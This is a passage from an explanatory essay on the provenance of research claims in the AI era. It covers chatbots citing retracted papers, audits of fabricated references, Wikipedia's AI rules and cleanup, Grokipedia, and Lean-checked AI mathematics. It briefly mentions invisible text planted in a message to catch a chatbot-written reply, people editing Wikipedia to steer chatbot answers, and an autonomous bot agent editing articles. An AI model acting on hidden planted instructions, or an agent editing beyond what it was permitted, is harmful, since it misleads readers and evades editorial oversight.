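Because the recognition rate is low, a model's answer that a paper has not been retracted is almost useless. If 20 of 10,000 papers are retracted and a model recognises 18% of those, about 16 retracted papers remain among the ones it clears. A cleared paper therefore has a 0.16% chance of being retracted, compared with 0.20% before the check. The benefit would probably be smaller for obscure papers.

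Chatbots with web access can still rely on retracted papers. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three chatbots with a question about each of 93 retracted papers on stem cells. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times, Grok 3 did so 53 times and DeepSeek once. DeepSeek's low count doesn't necessarily mean it was better at avoiding retracted papers, since ChatGPT-4o was also the best at finding the specific paper behind each question. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers. ChatGPT 5 did best, handling eight papers correctly in every task. Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, which their makers market for scientific work, handled none correctly in every task.

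Newer models have replaced all of these and may score much better. With any model, a developer could remedy the problem by having the software look up every DOI in Crossref before it answers.

*Dead Science Walking* proposes scoring AI research systems on this:

$$R_a = 1-\frac{\text{retracted papers cited without a warning}}{\text{papers cited in support of a claim}}$$

A review that cites 150 papers in support of its claims, three of them retracted, would have a high score of 0.98 even if those three were the trials on which its conclusion depends. *Dead Science Walking* therefore describes the score as informative mainly for disputed topics, where retracted papers are concentrated.

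### References to papers that never existed

An LLM can combine a real cardiologist's name, a real journal and a plausible title into a reference to a paper that does not exist. In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit of such references in *The Lancet*. It covered 2,471,758 biomedical papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central.

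CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how the review identified fabricated references. The papers contained about 126 million references, of which 97.1 million had a PubMed identifier. For each of these, software fetched the PubMed record and compared it with the title and other details given in the paper. If they didn't match, and the mismatch remained after several filters, the software searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If the title turned up in any of them, the reference counted as an ordinary error with the wrong identifier; otherwise, it counted as fabricated.

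The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers:

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two fake references. The worst was a paper on a technique in urinary surgery, in which 18 of the 30 references the team could check were fake. The fake references fitted the paper's narrow subject and listed real urologists as authors.

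The system's precision was 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 flagged references were not fabricated, or about 1.5 for every 10,000 papers. If these false alarms were spread evenly over the years, the rate of fabricated references in 2023 was closer to 2.5 per 10,000 papers than the published 4, and the rate in early 2026 was about 55 instead of 57. The proportional increase would then be even steeper. False alarms could explain the rise only if they had become far more common.

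Missed fakes are a bigger concern. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that Topaz and colleagues estimated how many flagged references were fake, but not how many fakes they had missed. They also excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the fakes they caught were those that a person or software had given the identifier of a different paper.

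Another large audit suggests that the number missed is very high. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv, PubMed Central and SSRN, a preprint server for the social sciences. Some titles are always missing from databases because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they counted only the excess over the share missing before LLMs. They estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025 across the four collections. Their estimate for PubMed Central was 8,140 in August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years.

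Their estimate could be too high if authors have begun to cite more reports and websites that no database covers, though the team tried to filter those out. It could also be too low, because a real title with invented authors counts as genuine. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found such a reference in a computing education paper, which credited prominent scholars in the field with somebody else's work.

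Neither audit proves that LLMs are to blame. Topaz and colleagues mention paper mills and deliberate fraud as other possible causes. But the steep rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with ChatGPT's help would have started to appear in large numbers, and Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in papers whose abstracts showed stronger signs of LLM use. The invented references were spread thinly across many papers rather than concentrated in a few, which suggests that authors accepted some of a chatbot's suggestions without looking them up.

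Editorial checks caught few of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. In the bioRxiv preprints they followed into journals, 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* page describes an editorial by a higher education journal's own editors in which at least nine of 31 references were nonexistent or wrong.

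### Invented archival files

A journal article leaves traces in several databases, so a failed search suggests that it doesn't exist. A letter in an archive is harder to check because it may exist in only one copy, and often only a general description of its box is online. In late 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross warned researchers that chatbots were making up references to files in its archives. Sarah Falls, head of researcher engagement at the Library of Virginia, told *Scientific American* that, by her estimate, about 15% of the emailed questions her staff received came from ChatGPT. She said it is much harder to prove that a unique document doesn't exist.

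History journals have begun to respond to AI-fabricated sources. 岳 (2026), in *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现，多家期刊声明抵制*, reports that in October 2026 the Chinese journal *Shilin* banned authors from using AI to invent historical sources and from citing AI-generated references that they hadn't verified. Authors also may not use AI to restore or colour a historical photograph, map or archival page that serves as evidence, and must supply the original scan if the editors ask for it. The rule on images is sensible, because a restored photograph may contain details that the model guessed.

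### Penalties and the tools behind them

arXiv's one-year ban is among the milder sanctions. When the Association for Computational Linguistics checked the final versions of papers accepted for its 2026 conference, it found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 of them, and it adopted rejection as the penalty. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, had already found nearly 300 such papers at the association's conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at a single meeting late in 2025.

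The Chinese journal *Science Technology and Engineering* has the strictest policy, according to 岳. It will reject or retract a paper with fabricated references, refuse all submissions from its authors for three to five years or permanently, and if necessary report them to their employers and funders. It will also delete a retracted paper from its website. NISO rightly advises against deletion except in rare cases such as a court order, since nobody can check what a deleted paper claimed or which later work relied on it.

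The journal defines fabrication broadly enough to include real references that don't support the sentence they are attached to, long lists of works the author never read, and second-hand citations presented as direct ones. The drug review could fall under the last of these, since it cites the trial but takes the claim from an LLM's summary. No reference checker would flag the citation, because the trial exists.

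Reference checkers also make many mistakes. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five of them on 104 references, 33 of which had problems.

| Tool | Problem references found (of 33) | Good references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

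The test was small, and HalRef expects papers in one conference format. But even at RefChecker's error rate, an editor checking a review with 150 genuine references would have to look up about 76 of them by hand. *Testing Our Foundations* began with 464 suspicious references and, after human checking, confirmed 30 as invented. A journal that imposed a five-year ban based on the software alone would punish many innocent authors.

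An editor at another Chinese journal told 中国青年报 (*AI让论文更好写，学术诚信如何“不掉链子”*, 2026) that some manuscripts contain references that look complete but have DOIs that lead to no paper. His office screens references with software and then rechecks the doubtful ones.

### How copying makes a false reference credible

An invented reference is easiest to expose when it first appears, because a search for its title still finds nothing. Suppose the drug review's author had asked an LLM for a second trial to support her sentence.

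1. The LLM supplies one, with a real cardiologist's name, a real journal and the year 2024. No such trial exists.
2. She pastes it into her reference list. The peer reviewers don't look it up, and the journal publishes the review.
3. Google Scholar's software reads the reference list and creates an entry for the trial, which shows that one paper has cited it.
4. A second author searches for the title and finds the entry. There is no link to the full text, but he assumes that the trial is behind a paywall, and he cites it too.
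5. The entry now shows two citations, and later ten. Someone preparing a systematic review sees a well-cited trial and mentions it as evidence.
6. A journal runs a reference checker that consults Google Scholar. The title matches, and the reference passes.

Ten papers now cite the trial, but they add no evidence because all the citations trace back to one LLM output. A reader might think that ten researchers had examined the trial. If an encyclopedia cites one of these papers, it can lead to another round of citations.

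Researchers have observed several of these steps separately. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that correspond to no real publication and exist only because papers cite them. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, other papers have already cited some of the references in Topaz's audit, and some appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care. Zhao's method is vulnerable at the last step because it accepted a title as genuine if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it consistently. The estimate would therefore miss fakes cited in this way.

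Phantom references are older than LLMs. "The art of writing a scientific article", supposedly published in 2000, collected almost 400 citations although it was only a sample reference in a publisher's instructions to authors. Many who cited it had probably forgotten to delete it from a template. That reference needed a widely distributed template to spread, whereas an LLM can invent a different paper for each user.

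### Claims that outlive the warning

Retraction labels and reference checkers both work on whole papers, so they can miss a retracted paper's claims when later articles repeat them without citing it. Hsiao and Schneider describe a study that followed a single retracted paper through two generations of citations. It started with 35 later articles that described the paper's methods or results, and found 161 further articles that cited those 35. Twenty-three of the 161 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it. Checking their reference lists against the Retraction Watch database would not have flagged the retracted paper.

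If a journal retracted a heart-drug trial, Crossref would record the retraction under the trial's DOI, the PDF would carry a watermark, and Zotero would alert researchers who had saved the reference. A review that cites the trial has a different DOI, so its page would show no warning, and its sentence "the drug halves the risk of heart attack" would stay unchanged. Someone who cited the review for that sentence would not list the trial, and an LLM's summary of the review might not contain any DOI to check.

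NISO recommends that publishers, where feasible, notify researchers whose work relies heavily on a retracted paper, such as a meta-analysis that includes its data. The publisher first has to find these works. A list of citing papers is easy to get, but it doesn't show which of them would change without the retracted paper. A PROV record would show this, if the citing authors had kept one.

An invented trial has no DOI to mark as retracted, so each journal that printed the reference has to correct its own paper. At the time of Topaz's audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers, or all but about 45.

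## Field observation of AI text in encyclopedias

Wikipedia's volunteer editors can delete an invented trial from an article within seconds, without asking a publisher. The site saves every version of every article, with the time of each change and the account that made it, so anyone can see the deletion and usually tell who wrote a given sentence. Readers can't tell who wrote each sentence of a journal article, because it normally appears once, in finished form, under all its authors' names. Wikipedia's rules also require a published source for anything readers are likely to challenge.

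### Tracing one sentence

Suppose Wikipedia's article on the heart drug contains the sentence "The drug halves the risk of heart attack", with a footnote to the review from the earlier example. The article has 1,000 saved versions. WikiBlame, a free search tool, can look for the sentence in version 500. It tries version 250 next if the sentence is there, and version 750 if it isn't. About ten checks find the version where the sentence first appeared. The reader can then compare that version with the previous one to see which words changed, which account changed them and when, and the *edit summary*, the editor's short note explaining the change. She can also list the account's other edits.

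This kind of search is reliable only if the sentence stayed in the article after it was added. If a vandal emptied the page and another editor restored it, the search may stop at the restoration and lead to the wrong account. Checking the versions one by one avoids the mistake but takes longer.

A bigger gap is that the edit history starts when an editor saves the text. If she pasted a sentence from a chatbot, the entry looks the same as if she had typed it. One large, polished addition is weak evidence of AI use, since many people draft in a word processor and paste the result. An editor may also save AI text that came from someone else. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) summarizes a panel held by the charity, which brings students to Wikipedia. In it, a writing teacher reports that a detector flagged some of her students' work because the articles they were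 editing already contained AI text.

According to a timeline on Wikipedia, its editors discussed a tag for AI-written edits in March 2023 and judged it impractical with the technology of the time. A failed proposal for a Wikipedia policy on large language models (LLMs) would have required editors to check all LLM output and name the model they had used. The current guidance on Wikipedia's LLM information page is to mention LLM use in the edit summary, which works only if editors are honest.

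Since September 2026, the English edition's editing software has also warned people who paste text containing a chatbot's metadata. ChatGPT, for instance, adds its name to some of the links it supplies. Such a link is good evidence that someone used ChatGPT, but they may have used it only to find the source, which the rules allow. Someone who cleans up the links before pasting won't see the warning.

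### From bots to a ban

Machine-written articles are much older than ChatGPT. Reeves and Simperl (2025) note in *Machines in the Margins* that Wikipedia's first bot created articles from US census results. More than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions were generated automatically, and a single user generated over a million in the Egyptian Arabic edition. Their quality can be poor, but the provenance of a census article is simple because, unlike LLM text, it comes from a table that editors can check. If the article gives the wrong population for a town, an editor can look up the figure and correct the bot's other articles too.

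The English edition restricted LLMs in stages:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Editors overwhelmingly reject a proposed policy on LLMs |
| August 2025 | Administrators may delete some unreviewed AI pages without the usual week of discussion |
| 24 November 2025 | A guideline tells editors not to generate new articles from scratch |
| 20 March 2026 | Editors may no longer use LLMs to generate or rewrite article content |
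| By June 2026 | Editors may remove a known AI user's edits without reviewing each one |

404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reported Wikipedia's August 2025 decision to allow speedy deletion of AI-generated articles. A page qualifies only if it has fairly unmistakable signs that nobody checked it. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* lists leftover phrases such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", references to papers that don't exist, and references to unrelated papers, such as beetle research in an article on computer science. An author can easily avoid these signs by deleting the leftover phrases and checking the references. The information page accordingly describes speedy deletion of AI pages as exceptional.

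The first version of Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models (LLMs), which Willison (2025) dates to 24 November, was only a few sentences long. It described LLMs as useful tools that are not good at creating entirely new articles. It left editors free to add generated paragraphs to existing articles.

The March 2026 version closed that loophole. Maiberg's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* and Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI generated articles* both report a vote of 40 to 2. Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026) mentions only a discussion involving more than 40 editors, which is consistent with 42 votes. In either case, a few dozen people set a rule for an encyclopedia with millions of articles. The exact count matters less than it would in an election because the editor who closes such a discussion is supposed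 to weigh the arguments as well as count the votes.

Adair links the stricter rule to AI agents as well as people. In early March, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others. Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby and proposed the guideline, pointed out that an agent can work around the clock and do damage on a much larger scale than a person with a chatbot.

### What editors may still do

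Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models (LLMs) at first let editors use an LLM to suggest "refinements" to their own writing, provided that it added no content and a person reviewed the result. A week later, the version quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) allowed only "basic copyedits". According to the information page, this means correcting spelling and punctuation, simple formatting, and occasionally splitting an overlong sentence, while any fundamental rephrasing counts as rewriting. Even a small correction by an LLM, such as changing "halved" to "halves", can alter a claim.

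Translation from another language's Wikipedia is the other exception. Under Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation, an editor may keep the raw output in a personal workspace if she immediately tags it for review by someone skilled in both languages. This is one of the few cases where the rules require a visible record of AI use.

The ban doesn't cover indirect use, such as asking an LLM for an outline or a critique. An editor therefore complies if she reads a chatbot's summary of the drug trial and then writes her own sentence, just as the review's author could comply with her journal's rules. But other Wikipedia editors can read the trial and change her sentence the same day.

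The German edition had already voted on the issue in February 2026. According to heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, almost two thirds of participants voted to forbid LLM-generated articles, with exceptions for machine translation, finding errors and research. The exceptions are similar to the English ones, but the margin was much narrower. The two groups voted on different proposals under different procedures, so the narrower margin doesn't show that German editors favor AI more.

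### Estimates of scale

*The rise of AI generated content in Wikipedia* (2024) set its detectors to flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, and they flagged over 5% of newly created English articles. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 1%, at least about 4% of the new articles were AI-generated. The detectors flagged smaller shares of new articles in German, French and Italian. Many flagged articles promoted their own authors or took sides in a controversy.

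WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who look for AI text, later worked with Pangram, the detection company, to estimate the AI-generated share of new articles and drafts. It was about 20% in late 2025 and 15 to 16% in early 2026. These figures aren't directly comparable to the 5% from 2024 because they include drafts, many of which never become articles. The decline seems to have started before the March ban, so the ban is unlikely to be the main cause. The November guideline may have discouraged some people, and others may have learned to disguise their AI text.

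Administrators delete many of the worst cases, and only administrators can read a deleted page's history. An outside researcher who samples the encyclopedia today will therefore get too favourable a picture.

*Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published by Wiki Education in January 2026, reports that Pangram flagged 178 of 3,078 articles from the organisation's programmes, or about 6%. The students in these programmes had teachers and training, so the result is a poor guide to anonymous newcomers, but it does show that AI text got into articles even where somebody was watching for it.

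AI text also reaches Wikipedia through cited sources. The French news site Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 Wikipedia references lead to 2,187 of them. Some of the statements these references support are probably true, and the sites may have copied them from decent newspapers. But a reader who follows the footnote reaches a page that perhaps nobody checked, and she can't use Wikipedia's edit history to trace the claim any further. According to the information page, editors should not cite LLM-created works unless a reliable publisher has verified them. To follow this guidance, editors have to be able to recognise such works.

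### How the volunteers work

WikiProject AI Cleanup began in 2023. One of its founders said in 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* that several editors had noticed unnatural prose and reproduced the style with ChatGPT. This gave them a list of catchphrases to search for.

Wikipedia volunteers now use a catchphrase only to decide where to start checking. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes the project's cleanup guide. A volunteer first checks whether the source cited for a suspicious sentence supports the claim. She then looks at the article's first version and at other recent additions by the editor who added the passage, using WikiBlame to identify that editor if necessary. The guide recommends talking to the editor before doing anything else, and asking rather than accusing if the evidence is unclear. Difficult cases go to a public noticeboard.

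The article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* shows why the second step matters. An AI-written passage in it cited real German and French works that were unrelated to the subject; the French one was about a different organism. A reference checker that looks up titles in a database would have passed both.

The most common fault in recent AI text may be a failure to link particular claims to particular sources. Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, finds that current models often get facts right and suggest relevant sources, but fail at this step. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, has found some failure of this kind in every passage that Pangram flagged in his courses. His observation is less conclusive than it sounds, because anyone who searches a student's text for a bad citation will often find one. A fair comparison would apply the same search to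 unflagged passages.

Under the English edition's rules, even a very high detector score is not a valid reason for speedy deletion. People sometimes write the way LLMs do, and paraphrasing, formatting or an unfamiliar model can mislead a detector. False alarms also add up when a detector screens thousands of pages. The score also doesn't show whether the cited source supports the sentence, which determines whether the sentence should stay. Both teachers on the panel treat a flag as a reason to talk to the student.

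Checking sources is slow, however, and a person with a chatbot can add text faster than volunteers can read it. Editors have responded by shifting the burden of proof. According to the information page, if it is certain or almost certain that AI generated a text, editors can remove it without finding a specific error, and anyone who wants it restored has to show that it complies.

Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content applies the same idea to an editor's past contributions. Volunteers may undo them without reviewing each one if the editor

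- is blocked for AI use,
- has become inactive,
- admits to using AI and agrees to the clean-up, or
- is the subject of an agreement on a noticeboard.

The edits must also match the timing and pattern of others that editors have judged very likely to be AI-generated. Anyone may restore the text after reviewing it and its sources, and then becomes responsible for it. The rule will sometimes remove accurate sentences, but editors can retrieve them from the page history. If administrators have deleted the whole article, an editor has to ask for the text first.

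### Editors who say they are innocent

In the forum thread *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a Wikipedia editor with 16 years' experience complained of being wrongly accused of adding AI text to an article that was mostly the editor's own work. Wikipedia's arbitration committee dismissed a formal complaint, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, rejected another. The editor also describes a dispute over the article on Fern Cave, a site of cultural importance to the Modoc people of California. The article's author had to deny four times that they had used AI. One message to the author contained invisible text designed to expose a chatbot if the author used one to reply, but it detected no chatbot use. The thread also mentions reports that several people left the German edition after unfair accusations.

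This account comes from one aggrieved party and can't show how often such accusations are wrong. But it describes a real difficulty. An author can't prove that she didn't consult a chatbot, and denying it, whether once or four times, gives a suspicious editor little evidence, because a guilty author would deny it too.

The edit history can help the accused as well as the accuser. The guideline on presumptive removal treats edits from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 as very unlikely to be AI-generated. An editor who has been active for 16 years has more than a decade of prose from before that date, and if it shares the stylistic habits of the disputed passage, the accusation is much weaker. Drafts saved on the site in small steps also help, but a newcomer has neither these nor the older prose. The March guideline requires more than stylistic signs before anyone imposes sanctions,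 and it recommends checking whether the text complies with content policies. If accusers always followed that advice, they could settle many disputes by checking the sources, without having to decide whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

### Circular sourcing

A source can't confirm a claim in Wikipedia if it took the claim from Wikipedia. In *circular sourcing*, somebody adds an unsupported statement to the encyclopedia, a journalist repeats it, and an editor later cites the journalist as evidence. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named the process "citogenesis" in 2011.

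In July 2008, Dylan Breves, a student from New York, edited the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it is also called the Brazilian aardvark. He had made up the name after he and his brother mistook some coatis for aardvarks on a trip to Brazil. British newspapers and a book from the University of Chicago later used it. When Eric Randall documented the case in *The New Yorker* in 2014, the Wikipedia article cited a 2010 story from *The Telegraph* to support the name.

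The finished article cited a respectable newspaper for the statement, but the edit history shows that the sentence appeared in 2008, two years before the story cited to support it. Randall also found no use of the phrase online before the edit. A late footnote is not suspicious in itself, because editors often find good sources for old sentences, but it is a reason to ask where the newspaper got the name.

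Nicknames are an odd case, since a coati that enough people call a Brazilian aardvark arguably is one. Repetition can't make a drug work.

LLMs can shorten the loop. Breves's invention took two years to come back as a newspaper citation. Ross reports that chatbots now pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly, so even obscure articles have become targets for people who want to influence chatbots' answers. If an AI-generated news site queries a chatbot about the heart drug the day after somebody edits the article, it can publish a paraphrase of the new sentence that evening. An editor who needs a footnote may then find it. The dates would still show which text came first, but a gap of a few hours is easier to overlook than one of two years, and a news site can put a false date on its page.

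### Encyclopedias written by AI

Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025. Its chatbot, Grok, generates some of the articles, and others are copied from Wikipedia, some nearly word for word. Visitors can't edit articles directly, but they can suggest corrections if they log in. Readers can open the source cited for a sentence that Grok generated, as they can on Wikipedia. But no person chose that source, so they can't trace the sentence to someone who can explain the choice.

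Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia soon after Grokipedia launched. They found that much of Grokipedia derived from Wikipedia, including articles that didn't carry the licence notice for copied text. Grokipedia's articles were much longer and cited far more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, including dozens of references to the conspiracy site Infowars and the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront. Wikipedia's list of unreliable sources is a questionable standard for judging Grokipedia, which Musk founded because he thinks Wikipedia is biased, but quality ratings from outside scholars gave a similar result. The study describes the first version of Grokipedia, which has changed since.

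Chatbots soon began to cite Grokipedia. In January 2026 *The Guardian* asked GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, more than a dozen questions, and it cited Grokipedia nine times. The reporters chose the questions, so the test can't show how common such citations were. The marketing-software company Ahrefs ran a larger test and told *The Verge* that Grokipedia appeared in ChatGPT's answers to about 263,000 of 13.6 million prompts, or roughly 2%. The English Wikipedia appeared in 2.9 million, or 21%. Ahrefs' prompts are not a random sample of what people ask, and newer models may choose their sources differently.

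Suppose Grokipedia had copied Wikipedia's sentence about the heart drug, and a Wikipedia editor then corrected "halves the risk" after reading the trial. Wikipedia's history would show her correction and her reasons, but the copy would stay unchanged until somebody suggested a change or the company updated the article. If a news site had also taken the old sentence from Wikipedia, a chatbot could cite both the news site and Grokipedia, and its user would see two sources that agree.

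## AI-made research and machine-checked proof

A chatbot user who finds two sources that agree about a heart drug can't rerun the trial to check them. If the claim were a theorem, she could in principle check the proof, and it wouldn't matter whether it came from Grokipedia or a professor. Mathematics is therefore a good place to test whether a claim still needs a known origin when people can check it.

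In practice, few people check a proof, which may take 200 pages and rest on dozens of earlier papers. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" that arises because no researcher can personally verify everything. Mathematicians have mostly relied on the author's reputation and a referee's report, so they too have depended on knowing where a result came from.

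### What Lean does

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. A very short one looks like this:

```
theorem self_sum_even (n : ℕ) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k :=
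  ⟨n, by ring⟩
```

The first line states that for every natural number $n$ there is a number $k$ such that $n+n=2k$. The second line proves it by setting $k=n$ and calling `ring`, a routine that writes out the detailed steps of the algebra. Lean's *kernel*, a small program, then checks those steps against the rules of logic. If the statement had ended in $2k+1$, the kernel would reject any attempted proof.

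In *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel applies the same check whether a mathematician wrote the steps or an LLM produced them after a thousand failed guesses.

Until recently, formal proofs took too much work for most mathematicians. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can follow to verify her own papers.

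A few technical risks remain. Lean had a soundness bug, a flaw that could make it accept a false proof, and the developers published a post-mortem in August 2026. A proof can also contain `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts with a warning, or an added axiom that assumes the difficult part. Lean lists the axioms a theorem depends on only when a user requests it. According to Alonso (2026), in *Weekly reads*, Lean's official reference now has a page on validating proofs.

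Size is a more practical obstacle. Anyone may check the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but it has 13 million lines, and few people have the hardware to check a proof that large. When Anthropic asked an outside mathematician to look at it, his machine ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him one with 96 processor cores, as he recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

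### Whether the statement is the right one

The kernel checks that a proof proves the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what the paper's prose means. Xena gives the example of a faulty formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which $a^n+b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ when $n$ is at least 3. The real theorem requires positive numbers, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so $0^3+0^3=0^3$ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the faulty version as well-formed, and the mistake shows up only when nobody can prove the statement.

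An expert can spot that mistake in two lines of code, but other statements are much longer. Mathlib, Lean's main library, has nearly 300,000 theorems, and human experts vet its definitions. One AI-written result, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, has a nine-line formal statement that uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. In contrast, the startup Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 2026, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions, and considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right.

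That is decent evidence, because most mistakes in a definition would make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. But it doesn't rule out a definition that is too loose. A definition that included every group, for example, would make the theorem easy to prove and worthless.

Once a proof has been machine-checked, its origin no longer matters, but a reader still needs to know who wrote the definitions and whether anyone compared them with the mathematics they stand for. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome large-scale formalisation but fear that a rush to formalise everything could do lasting damage. At a summit in October, 32 mathematicians recommended that subject experts guide the building of formal libraries, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026).

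### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. They covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had given the model. OpenAI says the model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems it tried.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Two results needed a different procedure, and a person edited the write-up of one of them, the result on the zeta function, for readability. For a smaller release in August, described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared all the manuscripts with the model's help. For most of the October papers, a person may have contributed only the choice of problem.

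About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but the code doesn't always prove what the paper claims. Xena counts 290 theorems with code and finds that for about 38 of them the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" beside the title could easily think that a computer had checked the main result.

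In mid-November nobody had yet systematically compared the formal statements with the prose, though Xena saw no reason to expect failures.

OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after the release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, but this is limited evidence for formal checking because more than half of all the released papers had no code and a single mistake caused all three withdrawals. A better argument for formal checking is that Lean's kernel would have rejected the wrong sign if the code had covered that step.

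The withdrawals also show why readers need to know what a proof depends on. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 62-page paper, on whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, that relies on two other new results from the same release. An error in either result would make the longer proof fail, even if every line of that proof were sound. Lean handles this well when all the papers are formalized, because a theorem can't use an unproved result without listing it as an assumption. When the proofs are in prose, readers have to trace the dependencies through the references.

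### What OpenAI recorded

A week before the release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent panel hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which lists what AI companies should disclose. The group first asks companies not to test advanced problems on private models. If they do, it asks for a record for each result.

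| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| The prompts | Prompts for ten results |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | Summaries for the same ten |
| Time and cost for each result | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing |
| How many similar problems the model failed to solve | About 4,000 attempted, 372 with results |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Some Lean code for about 45% of papers |
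| A repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own page on GitHub, with earlier versions kept public |

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises better citations and exposition and says the company is looking at community-run repositories. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2026) complained that outsiders knew nothing about the procedure, the model's design or its failure rate. The repository does give a rough failure rate, but his other points are mostly correct.

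A correct proof is still correct without the prompts, but the missing prompts matter a lot to someone who wants to know how capable the model is, or whether it could do the same in chemistry, where no kernel can check its answers.

### Two proofs of VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that month. The problem dates from the late 1970s and is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the best-known open question in computer science. It concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For the table with rows $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$, they are

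$$\text{determinant}=ad-bc \qquad\qquad \text{permanent}=ad+bc$$

For a table with $n$ rows, the determinant and the permanent both combine $n!$ products and differ only in the signs. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut, so a computer can find it in roughly $n^3$ steps. The theorem establishes that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, since the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any polynomial in $n$.

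Both proofs come with Lean versions, so readers don't have to trust either company about the logic. One checked proof is enough to establish a theorem, but a second can help check that the theorem was stated correctly in Lean. If the companies wrote their definitions separately, somebody could try to prove in Lean that the two formal statements are equivalent, and a mistake in one of them would probably show up in the attempt.

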